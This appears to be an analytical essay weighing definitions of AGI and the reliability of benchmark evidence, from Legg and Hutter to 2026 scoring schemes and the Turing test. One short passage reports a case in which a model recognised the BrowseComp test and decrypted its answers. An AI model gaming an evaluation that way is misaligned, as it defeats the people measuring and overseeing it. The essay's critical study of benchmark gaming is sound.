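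Nobody can calculate an LLM's exact score, because no general procedure exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition "is not straightforward". The measure has no pass mark. Its scale extends from agents that act at random to an ideal agent that no computer could run, and Legg and Hutter are unsure where a human would fall on it. They wonder whether people would score much higher than some learning algorithms, since so much of the brain is specialised for handling the human senses.

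In 2007 Legg and Hutter provided a scale of intelligence without a threshold, so their scale alone can't settle the response's claim that there is "no evidence that the original standards have been met". Most people have human ability in mind as the threshold, but that has to come from another source.

### Flexible performance, whatever produces it

The response represents its source correctly on flexibility. Legg and Hutter call the ability to adapt to many kinds of situation "a defining characteristic" of intelligence. They write that if someone changed the rules of chess, Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it.

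They also anticipated the complaint about benchmarks. They called most intelligence tests static because these consist of one-off problems and do not directly measure learning. They wanted dynamic tests, in which the subject gets feedback after each problem and has to use it on the next. They doubted that human IQ tests would suit machines, because those tests rely on the assumption that the test-taker is not a bundle of special tricks for answering IQ questions. That assumption is safe for a person, but a program could earn a respectable score and be "next to useless" at anything else.

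Legg and Hutter's view of learning speed also counts against the essay's example of the slow and fast chess masters. They would agree that the two play equally well, but they attribute the ability to handle a hard problem immediately to experience, and they equate intelligence with adapting and learning as quickly as the problem allows. The Olympiad papers and PhD-level questions in the essay's expert tier are static tests that mostly measure what a model can do after training.

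Legg and Hutter's 2007 measure does not support the response's fourth step, that different processes can produce similar behaviour. They describe their approach as "unabashedly functional". They consider the philosopher Ned Block's objection that a machine could pass the Turing test by looking up every answer in a gigantic table, and reply that they would not care how such a machine worked if it really did well across a huge range of environments. They give Searle a similar answer, that understanding matters to them only so far as it affects performance, in which case their measure already accounts for it. Tim Maudlin's similar table would count as highly intelligent by that measure.

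One version of the fourth step still holds. The definition covers all computable environments, but any real test covers only a few, and knowing how a system works can help predict how it will do in the rest. A doctor who learns that a student memorised last year's exam has good reason to expect the student to struggle on the ward, even without a theory of what understanding is. Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue partly in this way when they say that matching outputs do not show whether the underlying process supports reliable generalisation. They go beyond their source when they treat the process as important apart from what the system will do.

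The response lists "autonomous goal-directed behavior" among the original standards, but the 2007 framework supports this one less clearly. Its agents do pursue goals, and Legg and Hutter say that intelligence without any objective would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. But the goals are set from outside, through the reward, so an agent could get the highest possible score without ever choosing its own goal.

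### Marcus's definition and Legg's

Marcus's definition includes the comparison with humans that Legg and Hutter left out. He defines AGI as any flexible, general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed those of humans. *The Five Stages of AGI Grief* dates this definition to May 2023 and says that Legg and Goertzel both approved it at the time. But *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, published in 2023, says that Marcus gave it about eighteen months earlier, around the time he offered Elon Musk a bet, so the right year is almost certainly 2022. He offered the bet in reply to Musk's prediction of AGI by 2029. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* contrasted AGI with narrow systems that play chess or fold proteins.

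Marcus and Ernest Davis attached five tests to the bet. The tests included following the plot and the characters' motives in a film, doing the same for a novel, and cooking competently in an unfamiliar kitchen. One of the harder tests was converting mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check. By Marcus's count, untrained people could do three of the five. Chen and colleagues would exclude the other two because most people would fail them.

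The definition adds reliability to Legg and Hutter's requirements. Marcus's wording sets reliability at the human level, but he sometimes asks for more. In 2023 he argued that nobody would buy a calculator merely because it was better than the average human, and that an AGI should decline what it cannot do and "have the wisdom to know the difference". That is a sensible standard for a product, but most people don't meet it, so a system could be as reliable as a person, as the definition requires, and still fall short.

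Marcus made that argument in response to a new statement from Legg, who by then expected AGI fairly soon. Legg defined it as "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks" that people can typically do. Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that moved the goalposts a long way, because it required only that AI outperform untrained people, not that it cope with new things.

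This is partly right, because Legg's phrase, like the essay's, defines AGI by tasks, and a system could do well on a long list of familiar tasks without being able to take up an unfamiliar one. But "virtually all" is a demanding requirement. People can typically learn a new board game from its rules and take over a stranger's half-finished job, so a system that could not do such things would fail to meet Legg's definition as well as Marcus's. The two definitions differ mainly when somebody replaces "virtually all cognitive tasks" with the tasks that have benchmarks.

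### Definitions by work, by level and by learning

The best-known economic definition of AGI is in OpenAI's charter: "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Marcus recalls a later version that specified 80% of such work. He also cites a report in The Information that Microsoft and OpenAI were considering a threshold of $100 billion in profits. By that standard, he says, the iPhone achieved AGI long ago.

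Marcus's serious objection is that a company could replace every job with a separate specialised program and still have nothing general. The OpenAI charter's plural "systems" allows this, whereas Gubrud defined AGI as a system usable almost anywhere. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) adds that a machine may displace a worker because it is cheap, whether or not it matches the worker's thinking. The charter drops any explicit demand for novelty, but "weakening" is not quite the right word for OpenAI's change, because the charter also requires much more autonomy than Legg and Hutter did and requires machines to outperform people, whereas Marcus would accept equal performance.

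Quattrociocchi and colleagues also say that the redefinitions arose alongside commercial incentives. OpenAI had a contract with Microsoft, which invested $1 billion in the company in 2019. Under terms announced in October 2025, some of Microsoft's rights would last until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would have to verify the declaration. Aguilera Briones reports that in April 2026 the two companies made Microsoft's licence non-exclusive and stopped tying the remaining payments to technological milestones. For several years, a company with a large financial interest in the answer had a say in whether AGI had been reached. The public documents do not show that this changed anyone's definition, and Aguilera Briones infers no motive from them.

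Google DeepMind replaces the single threshold with levels from "emerging" to "superhuman" and treats autonomy separately. Chollet bases his definition on how efficiently a system learns skills that nobody prepared it for. His ARC-AGI puzzles test this, and the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24% on the private set. Of the newer definitions, Chollet's is the closest to what the response says AGI always meant.

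Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, has a related complaint in Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026). He thinks a truly intelligent system would not have to read the whole internet or use vast computing power on a simple query. Legg and Hutter would have accepted the point about reading, since their measure rewards fast learning from experience, but rejected the one about computing power, because they saw no reason to limit computing resources in the definition. They remarked that a rat with human-level abilities would not be more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

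### One claim under several definitions

In June 2026, Aguilera Briones presented a framework called DAF-AGI to show how much the choice of definition matters. It rates definitions of AGI on whether they yield a usable test, require breadth, take a clear position on autonomy, specify the standard of comparison, and stay stable over time. A separate audit records who wrote each definition, who profits from it, and who may change it.

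The framework's main test uses the strong claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Aguilera Briones composed this claim from arguments common between 2023 and 2025 and doesn't attribute it to anyone. The result of the test depended on the type of definition.

| Type of definition | What counts as the achievement | Result for the claim |
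|---|---|---|
| Performance | Beating people at tasks | Yes, if the chosen tasks are broad enough |
| Economic | Replacing human labour | Undecided without evidence about labour |
| Levels | Position on a scale of depth and breadth | "Emerging", below competent AGI |
| Psychometric | Matching an educated adult's whole range of abilities | No |
| Skill learning | Learning new tasks efficiently | No |
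| Deflationary | None, since it rejects any single definition | No verdict |

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues including Marcus, proposed the psychometric definition. Like the claim being assessed, it compares AI with a well-educated adult. The claim holds if a system only has to beat that adult at many tasks, but not if it has to match the adult in every area. Aguilera Briones objects that people who make the claim use the demanding comparison without saying that they have adopted the easier rule.

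A supporter of the claim could answer that the stricter definitions use the wrong standard, and that a system that does most of what an educated adult is paid to do should not also have to solve contrived puzzles. Aguilera Briones grants that this argument has force, but points out that it is about which definition people should adopt, so more test results would not settle it.

The trial has serious limits, most of which the paper acknowledges. One person selected the definitions, wrote the claim, devised the criteria and did all the scoring, and nobody has checked whether a second scorer would agree. The evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the two outright failures apply to older systems. The claim is also cruder than the essay's. Chen and colleagues name the domains in which they expect strength, and they say that a system which acts only on request can qualify, which the invented claim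 doesn't address. The essay would therefore do better on at least one of the five points. It would still be weak on the main one, because Chen and colleagues also have to decide how broad is broad enough.

### Announcements in 2026

Company leaders mostly skipped this step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and, as Musser reports, said that AGI might have arrived or be imminent. Jensen Huang of NVIDIA declared in a post on X that AGI had arrived and pointed to the NVIDIA hardware behind the model, according to Kanchwala's *'AGI Has Arrived': Nvidia's Jensen Huang Declares, Credits OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that this hardware amounts to more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, with 400,000 more on the way.

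It was Huang's second such declaration of the year. The first time, he cited the popularity of AI agents, according to TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*. No definition in this history includes a product's popularity or the number of chips used to train it as a criterion. Unlike Huang, Greg Brockman has a definition in his company's charter, but he offered none himself and so gave no way to check whether Astra outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

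The people who had argued about the term for longer also disagreed. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did nothing he couldn't do himself, though it worked faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. The first remark is not an objection to human-level AGI and might even support it, since Goertzel can do a great deal. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the 2023 Noema essay, still held that AGI had arrived years before, with the first large language models. He suggests that predicting text is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it becomes capable of much more, because predicting what people write requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

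### Who moved the goalposts

Marcus accuses his opponents of lowering the standard for AGI, while they accuse sceptics of raising it. When Legg gave his definition in 2023, he added that some people now wanted a bar "so high that most humans wouldn't pass it", and took this as a sign of progress. *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, by Deni Ellis Béchard in Scientific American, makes the case at more length. A friend of Béchard's suggested that most people in 1995 would have called today's systems humanlike, or even superhuman. Béchard also cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical once a machine acquires it. Chess was seen as a mark of thinking until Deep Blue won in 1997, after which it mattered much less. GPT-4.5 got little attention when it passed the Turing test in 2025.

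In 2007, Legg and Hutter compared intelligence with randomness. Statisticians run a set of tests to check whether a sequence is random, but anyone who knows the tests can construct a regular sequence that passes them all. The right reaction, they wrote, is to keep the definition and look for better tests. Dropping chess after 1997 was a reaction of this kind. Deep Blue had shown that a machine could play superb chess without being able to do anything else, so chess was a bad test of general ability, and people who had always wanted general ability were justified in dropping it. A sceptic could defend giving up on the Turing test in the same way. This defence becomes less convincing each time a sceptic uses it, especially if the sceptic never says in advance which result would be enough.

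Marcus did say so in advance, in the bet with Musk, and he insists that he has not moved the goalposts. His wording has stayed the same, but the 2026 response applies a standard that his definition does not mention, autonomous goal-directed behaviour. Whether this is an addition depends on what "autonomous" means. The idea of a system that can get through a long job without supervision is as old as the term, since a system could not run Gubrud's mine by answering one question at a time. But the early sources do not support reading "autonomous" as having purposes of one's own. Gubrud worried about a fully automated war machine because people could order it into action "without delay or resistance", and Legg and Hutter's agents take their goals from the reward.

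## Scoring breadth when abilities are uneven

Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a recent definition of AGI alongside the historical ones. They say that an October 2025 paper by Hendrycks and colleagues reaffirmed that AGI requires "robustness, dependable generalization beyond curated benchmarks, and resistance to systematic failure", and that current systems fall short on these criteria. Marcus is one of that paper's 33 authors. Its authors tested LLMs and did find that they fall well short of AGI, but mostly for other reasons.

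### Ten abilities, ten points each

Hendrycks and colleagues measure AI against a well-educated adult using the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human cognition. Psychologists developed the theory over about a century by giving people many different tests and finding which scores rise and fall together. It puts general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow skills at the bottom. Hendrycks and colleagues adapted human tests for ten broad abilities and gave each ability ten points, with a total of 100 counting as AGI.

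| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the typos in a long document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Solve a competition algebra problem | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out an unstated sorting rule from feedback | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Answer questions about a film just shown | 2 | 4 |
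| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story two days later | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; avoid inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Recognise a shape after rotation | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Respond as soon as a signal appears | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The weights are equal because the authors don't know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, scores on reasoning puzzles predict performance on other tests well, but the authors see no guarantee that the same holds for AI.

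Some of the marks are all-or-nothing, so a zero doesn't always mean that the ability is missing. A model earns the four points for avoiding hallucination only if it hallucinates on fewer than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Khoja and Hiscott (2025), in *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, put GPT-5's rate at more than 30%, so it earned nothing. Khoja also co-wrote the definition. To earn points for visual reasoning, a model similarly has to be proficient at every task in the group. GPT-5 got none, although it scored 70.8% on part of one spatial test, against an average of 88.9% for people and 43.8% for GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

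Most people can't get full marks. One set of pattern puzzles gives them only for a result in the top tenth of the population. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that 100% describes someone who has mastered everything they test. Chen and colleagues argue against demanding perfection, which implies that a pass mark of 100% is too high.

That doesn't excuse GPT-5's lowest score, because the memory tests are mostly easy for people. A tester gives the system a short story, a phone number, a limerick or an invented cipher, and asks about it in a new session after 48 hours' worth of other experience. GPT-5 scored zero on all of these, and on a test of whether it still followed a user's stated preferences a week later.

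### Where the missing points are

Robustness is a check on the scores rather than one of the ten abilities. A high exam score counts only "subject to memorization and robustness checks", and the authors advise graders to rephrase questions or use similar new ones in case a company has trained on the test. Only one ability, on-the-spot reasoning, covers coping with novelty, and GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10 on it.

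GPT-5 lost 43 points: ten for memory storage, seven for speed, six each for working memory, retrieval and vision, four for hearing, three for on-the-spot reasoning and one for general knowledge. Only the three for reasoning relate directly to novelty, or seven if hallucination, which lost GPT-5 four points, counts as "systematic failure". The response is therefore right that GPT-5 doesn't meet this definition, but it misdescribes what the definition requires.

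The paper's wording is closest to the response's in a passage on "capability contortions", its term for using a strength to make up for a weakness. For example, a model without lasting memory can seem to have it if someone supplies all the relevant documents at the start of each session. The authors write that such workarounds can create "a brittle illusion of general capability".

The scoring fits less well with the response's fourth step, that similar behaviour can come from different processes. GPT-5 got ten out of ten for mathematics based on its answers, regardless of how it arrived at them. But Hendrycks and colleagues chose some tests with the process in mind. They ask about the story in a new session, so a model can't succeed by keeping the whole text in its context, and the result depends on whether the system stored anything. This is the kind of better test that Agüera y Arcas and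 Norvig called for in 2023.

Test failures also need interpretation. Khoja and Hiscott report that leading models do worse than most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a set of visual pattern puzzles, when the models are given the images. When the same puzzles are described in words, the top models score 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. The lost points count against the models' reasoning, although the problem is probably their perception.

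### Averages and bottlenecks

Adding up ten equally weighted scores is equivalent to averaging them, so a strong ability can make up for a missing one. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a system could score 90% overall with zero for memory storage, yet a form of "amnesia" would still severely limit it. They recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

A geometric mean, by contrast, is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so it is zero if any ability scores zero. The table below converts GPT-5's scores to percentages and changes only the memory storage score.

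| Memory storage | Ordinary average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (the published score) | 57% | 0% |
| 1% | 57% | 39% |
| 30% | 60% | 54% |

Raising the memory score from 0% to 1% adds 39 points to the geometric mean and almost nothing to the average. GPT-5's geometric mean therefore depends almost entirely on whether its memory is absent or very poor, and marks with thresholds can't distinguish the two.

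Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a compromise between the two. Fourati argues that general intelligence needs adequate competence in every essential ability, because human abilities depend on one another and the weakest part often limits a complex system. The measure uses a family of averages. For ten scores s₁ to s₁₀,

M(p) = [(s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10]^(1/p)

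When p is 1, M is the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, M becomes the geometric mean, and at −1 it is the harmonic mean, which a single low score pulls down further. Fourati calculates M for every p between −1 and 1 and averages the results. By this measure GPT-5 scores 24%, compared with an ordinary average of 58%, and GPT-4 scores 7%, compared with 27%. Fourati's 58% for GPT-5 is one point above the published total.

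The 24% depends heavily on one score of zero. The formula doesn't work when a score is zero, so Fourati substitutes a tiny positive number. Without it, GPT-5's geometric mean would be zero instead of the reported 16%, and a larger substitute would have given a larger figure. Fourati also found that raising the memory storage score to 30%, with the other scores unchanged, increased the measure substantially. The published scores give a result in the mid-50s for this case. One moderate improvement would therefore more than double a measure of general intelligence, with no change in GPT-5's reasoning, vision or hearing.

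The score also depends on how finely someone divides up the abilities. When Fourati applies a geometric mean within auditory processing, GPT-5's score there drops from about 60% to nearly zero, because it earned nothing for rhythm, musical judgment or telling speech sounds apart, despite full marks for transcribing speech. This rule is too strict, because someone who understands every word but can't keep a beat would count as having almost no auditory ability.

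Fourati points out that 24% is close to GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles, where two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10%. This is weak support, since a percentage on one test has no fixed relation to a percentage on another. Harder puzzles would have lowered both scores without any change in GPT-5.

Fourati then applied the measure to 17 ordinary benchmarks, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored highest, at 67%. That doesn't make it nearly three times as general as GPT-5, because the benchmarks cover science, mathematics, programming, images and long documents but don't test memory from one session to the next. A stricter average can't reveal a weakness in an ability that wasn't tested, and Fourati warns against reading the score as a fraction of AGI.

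### Whether one ability predicts another

In people, a single factor typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the differences in scores across a set of mental tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, by David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, looks for a similar factor in LLMs. Krakauer collected scores on 14 benchmarks for 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025. More than half of the possible scores are missing, partly because many newer models have no scores on the older benchmarks and the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models were released.

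Eight of the benchmarks had enough overlapping results to compare, and every pair correlated positively. The average correlation was 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement. For the 19 models with complete results on five benchmarks, a single factor accounted for 90% of the variation, much more than a single factor does in people.

Part of this is an effect of time. Ten-year-olds beat five-year-olds at both reading and running, so a mixed group of children would show a strong link between the two even if neither skill helped the other. Newer models likewise tend to beat older ones at everything. Krakauer acknowledges this, and adds that developers train on overlapping text and aim at the same benchmarks. The pattern is less clear within shorter periods. On a set of four benchmarks, the factor accounted for 92% of the variation among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024. It accounted for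 64% among four models from September 2024 onwards, when developers had begun training models to reason at length before answering. This might mean models are becoming more specialised, but four models are too few to show it.

The five benchmarks behind the 90% figure cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate science. Good results on some are a reason to expect good results on the others, which gives Chen and colleagues some support, but they are much weaker evidence of abilities outside written academic work. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and none for memory storage, whereas in a person, full marks for mathematics would be excellent evidence that they could remember the previous week.

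### Comparing systems with a sample of people

Burnell and colleagues do not calculate a total score. Their framework, which appeared in spring 2026, also has ten faculties, but a different set that includes attention, learning, social cognition and metacognition (a system's knowledge of its own thinking). They would measure speed separately, since it depends partly on hardware. Researchers would give the same unpublished tasks, under the same conditions, to an AI system and to a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people in the sample that the system outperformed.

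This leaves little room for strengths in some faculties to offset weaknesses in others. Burnell and colleagues expect a system with a significant weakness in even one faculty to fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. They describe a system that scores above the human median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the people in the sample.

Most adults would not match that profile, even though it is built from adult medians. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the true share is larger, but it must be below half unless the same people are above the median on all ten. Burnell and colleagues don't call the profile a pass mark for AGI, and anyone who used it as one would have to explain why a machine needs a more even profile than most people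 have.

The framework does not support the response's fourth step, because it is deliberately limited to what a system can do, not how it does it. It also does not yet provide an assessment of any real system. The paper's three profiles are hypothetical, and good tests of attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition are scarce.

### Lasting memory in 2026

Nobody appears to have published a full set of scores for a 2026 model under either scheme. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still gave results only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. Models have improved on other measures. The research group Epoch AI rates general capability on an index with a single number, and the best score rose from about 153 for Gemini 3 Pro to 162 for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. But a single number can't show whether a particular ability is still missing.

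The available judgments about memory are estimates. In *Do we already have AGI?*, Todd expected GPT-5.4, a March 2026 model, to do better than GPT-5, especially on memory, if it ran inside a harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a way to act. Todd doubted that GPT-5.4 would reach 100%, and thought AI was still worse than almost all humans at learning from experience over more than about a week.

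Khoja and Hiscott considered memory storage the only gap that needed a breakthrough, perhaps one as large as the first reasoning models, and expected ordinary engineering to close the other gaps. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a company would release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note to Khoja and Hiscott's article, Khoja reported more confidence in this forecast because of newer models.

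Developers normally fix an LLM's internal numbers once training ends. Within a session the model can use whatever is in its context window, the text it can take in at one time, but the next session starts afresh. A harness can get round this by saving notes and loading them later. Whether those notes count as memory depends on the scoring scheme. Hendrycks and colleagues ban external tools from their memory tests and suggest that real long-term memory might be a module that keeps adjusting the model's numbers in response to experience. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including any built-in tools, though they admit that this is like concluding that a calculator makes a person more intelligent.

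People keep notes too, and a system that reliably finds and uses its own can do much of what memory does. Notes would probably be enough for the phone number, the limerick and the cipher, but less useful for recognising a voice from two days before. Having a record of a job is also different from getting better at it with practice. The memory tests cover facts, faces, stories and procedures but do not directly measure that kind of improvement, so even a perfect score would leave part of the question unanswered.

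### What "sufficient breadth" leaves open

The phrase "sufficient breadth" leaves open whether a strong ability may offset a missing one. The essay's five domains, from mathematics to creative tasks, don't include memory, and a system without memory could do well in all five, one session at a time. The essay's informal definition, "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", is harder for such a system to meet, because teaching a class for a term, supervising building work and getting to know a client all take longer than a session.

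Both the geometric mean and the ordinary average can give unreasonable scores. A deaf adult would score zero for auditory processing, and therefore zero overall under a geometric mean. With an ordinary average, a system that cannot reason about new problems could still score 90%.

The deaf adult is plainly intelligent, and can use signing and reading for most of what other people use hearing for. People with Korsakoff's syndrome, whom David Duffy mentioned at Daily Nous, are a closer parallel to an LLM. They can often converse and reason but have great trouble forming new memories. We don't conclude that they have lost their general intelligence, but many of them need someone else to manage their affairs. They also learned most of what they know while their memory still worked.

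These cases suggest that a strength can offset a gap when it does the same job as the missing ability. Chen and colleagues could accept this, since they call intelligence a functional property. A large context window serves as lasting memory for an afternoon's task, so GPT-5's zero for memory matters little there. A month-long task requires notes that work nearly as well as an employee's memory, so the essay's claim of breadth depends on how well the harness keeps and uses them.

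## How a high test score can mislead

GPT-5's full marks for mathematics are relevant to general intelligence only if the questions measure mathematical ability. Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what its makers say it measures. A written exam on swimming strokes would have little construct validity as a test of swimming, however fairly the examiners marked it. Much of Chen and colleagues' expert tier depends on benchmarks having construct validity. Quattrociocchi and colleagues doubt that they do, because benchmarks are "often easily gamed".

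### What a high score is worth

Suppose 100 systems have a certain ability and 100 lack it. On a test that hasn't been gamed, 90 of the systems with the ability score high, and so do 10 of those without it. A high scorer therefore has a 90% chance of having the ability. If gaming raises the number of high scorers without the ability from 10 to 60, that chance falls to 60%, because only 90 of the 150 high scorers have it.

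More tests help if unable systems pass each one for a different reason. An unable system would then pass three gamed tests only 22% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6) and an able one 73% of the time, so confidence that a system passing all three is able recovers to 77%. It doesn't recover if one cause inflates all three scores. Suppose five in nine unable systems have trained on the answers to every test and always pass, while the other four in nine pass any given test one time in ten. The pass rate for unable systems on a single test is still 60%, but 56% of them now pass all three.

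| Evidence | Able systems that pass | Unable systems that pass | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One clean test | 90% | 10% | 90% |
| One gamed test | 90% | 60% | 60% |
| Three gamed tests, separate causes | 73% | 22% | 77% |
| Three gamed tests, one shared cause | 73% | 56% | 57% |

In the last row, confidence is slightly lower than after one test because able systems sometimes make mistakes, unlike the systems that have the answers.

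Chen and colleagues let evidence accumulate across tests. These percentages are invented, but they show that the weight of that evidence depends on whether the tests share a weakness. One such weakness is shared preparation, which Krakauer mentioned as a possible reason why benchmark scores rise together.

### Questions the model has seen before

SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming tasks taken from open-source software. OpenAI released it in August 2024, and developers soon used it as a standard measure of coding ability. OpenAI advised them to stop using it in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). Many developers train their models on the same public software that the tasks come from, and every leading model OpenAI tested could reproduce fixes that human programmers had originally written.

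The benchmark also had faulty checks that rejected working solutions, which lowered scores. The best result had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined the tasks that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. At least 59.4% of these had faulty checks. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark, so a model that solved every task except the faulty ones would score at most about 84%. To do better, it would have to meet requirements that the task description leaves out, which is much easier for a model that has already seen the accepted answer.

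OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations*, OpenAI estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks are broken. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, proposes the rule "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include checks for leaked answers, any hidden requirements in the tasks, and a second score on a cleaner subset.

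A model can also get the answers during a test. BrowseComp measures how well models find obscure information online. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model recognised the test and decrypted the answers.

Researchers can look for contamination by comparing a model's scores on old and new questions. According to The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. Such a drop suggests memorization, unless the later problems are harder.

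### Practice on similar questions

A model can score higher on a test without having seen any of the test questions if its developers train it enough on similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task, and they don't consider it cheating. They compared 56 base models, which have learned to predict text but have not had the later training that turns them into chatbots. The tests were MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many academic subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Models trained after November 2023 beat older models that had used the same amount of computing by 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The researchers then gave every model the same extra training on similar questions, and the newer models' lead disappeared.

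They also found a way to tell practice from memorization. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models showed no unusual advantage. When they put the same questions into MMLU's multiple-choice format, the advantage appeared. Models that had memorized the answers should have done well in both formats, so the newer ones had probably become better at answering multiple-choice questions.

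Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied a small mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and several versions that other groups had trained further to improve reasoning. By those groups' own figures, their versions beat the original by 27 points on average. To familiarise all the models with the tests, Wang and Heckel first trained each one on a single solved example. Then, without giving it any more correct answers, they had it answer the test questions many times and rewarded it for agreeing with its own most common answer. Afterwards, the gap between the original and the other versions almost vanished.

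To check whether the models had merely adapted to those particular questions, they trained them on half of the test and scored them on the other half. Accuracy was nearly the same on both halves. One model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead. It had learned from a stronger model's output, so some further training seems to improve reasoning.

The response criticizes this kind of practice, and these experiments show that it can account for large differences between models. They also show that scores can be too low, since the original mathematics model could solve many more of the problems than its first score suggested. Wang and Heckel found the same with a benchmark of clinical cases, where a model that scored poorly at first became about as accurate as human doctors once it was familiar with the task.

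That reflects well on the models' knowledge but not on their flexibility, because a flexible system shouldn't need much practice with an exam's format to show what it knows. However, these were small models, and outside researchers cannot retrain most of the leading ones to see whether they behave the same way.

Tests of people have a similar problem. *Line Goes Up?* cites research in which coaching people on one part of an IQ test raised their scores on that part but made those scores less predictive of performance on other tasks (*Line Goes Up?*, 2025). A coached score can therefore be genuine but a weaker measure of general ability.

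### Choosing which scores to publish

Companies almost always announce a new model with benchmark results, and The Yale Review notes that they usually choose benchmarks on which the model beats its competitors. This can mislead even if every test is clean. Suppose a company runs ten independent tests, and a system without the ability has a 10% chance of passing each. That system has a 65% chance of passing at least one. If the company publishes only its best result, a reader who thinks it was the only test will be 90% confident that the system has the ability, when the right figure is about 61%. This error is nearly as large as the one caused by gaming in the first example.

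In December 2026, Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, which measures how consistently a model answers easy questions correctly. A rival company's model came first, with 92.4% (Rojas, 2026, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*). The test measures unreliability that an ordinary average hides. A model that answers a question correctly 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of getting it right a hundred times in a row.

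Researchers can pick the most promising set-up without inflating the result if they then test it on new data. Jones and Bergen (2025) did this in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, which reports the experiment behind the essay's lowest tier of evidence. They tried seven models and five prompts in a pilot study, kept the best, registered their hypotheses, and then ran the test on new participants. But the 73% that Johnson cites for GPT-4.5 is the higher of two results, and the same model scored 36% with a plainer prompt.

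### The Turing test and its judges

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen (not Leon Bergen, who co-wrote the essay) recruited 126 psychology students in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. In each game, a judge exchanged text messages with a person and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the person. The researchers analysed 1,023 games, with a median of eight messages per game.

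The plain prompt told the model that it was about to take a Turing test and should convince the judge it was human, and added some background information. The persona prompt also told it to act like an introverted 19-year-old interested in internet culture and video games. It was to write very short replies, use some slang, leave out full stops at the end of sentences, and not pretend to know much about the world. For comparison, the researchers included GPT-4o, an older model, and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules.

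| Machine | Judged human | Students as judges | Prolific workers as judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 73% | 69% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 56% | 45% | 65% |
| Llama 3.1, plain prompt | 38% | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4.5, plain prompt | 36% | 28% | 42% |
| ELIZA | 23% | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o, plain prompt | 21% | 17% | 25% |

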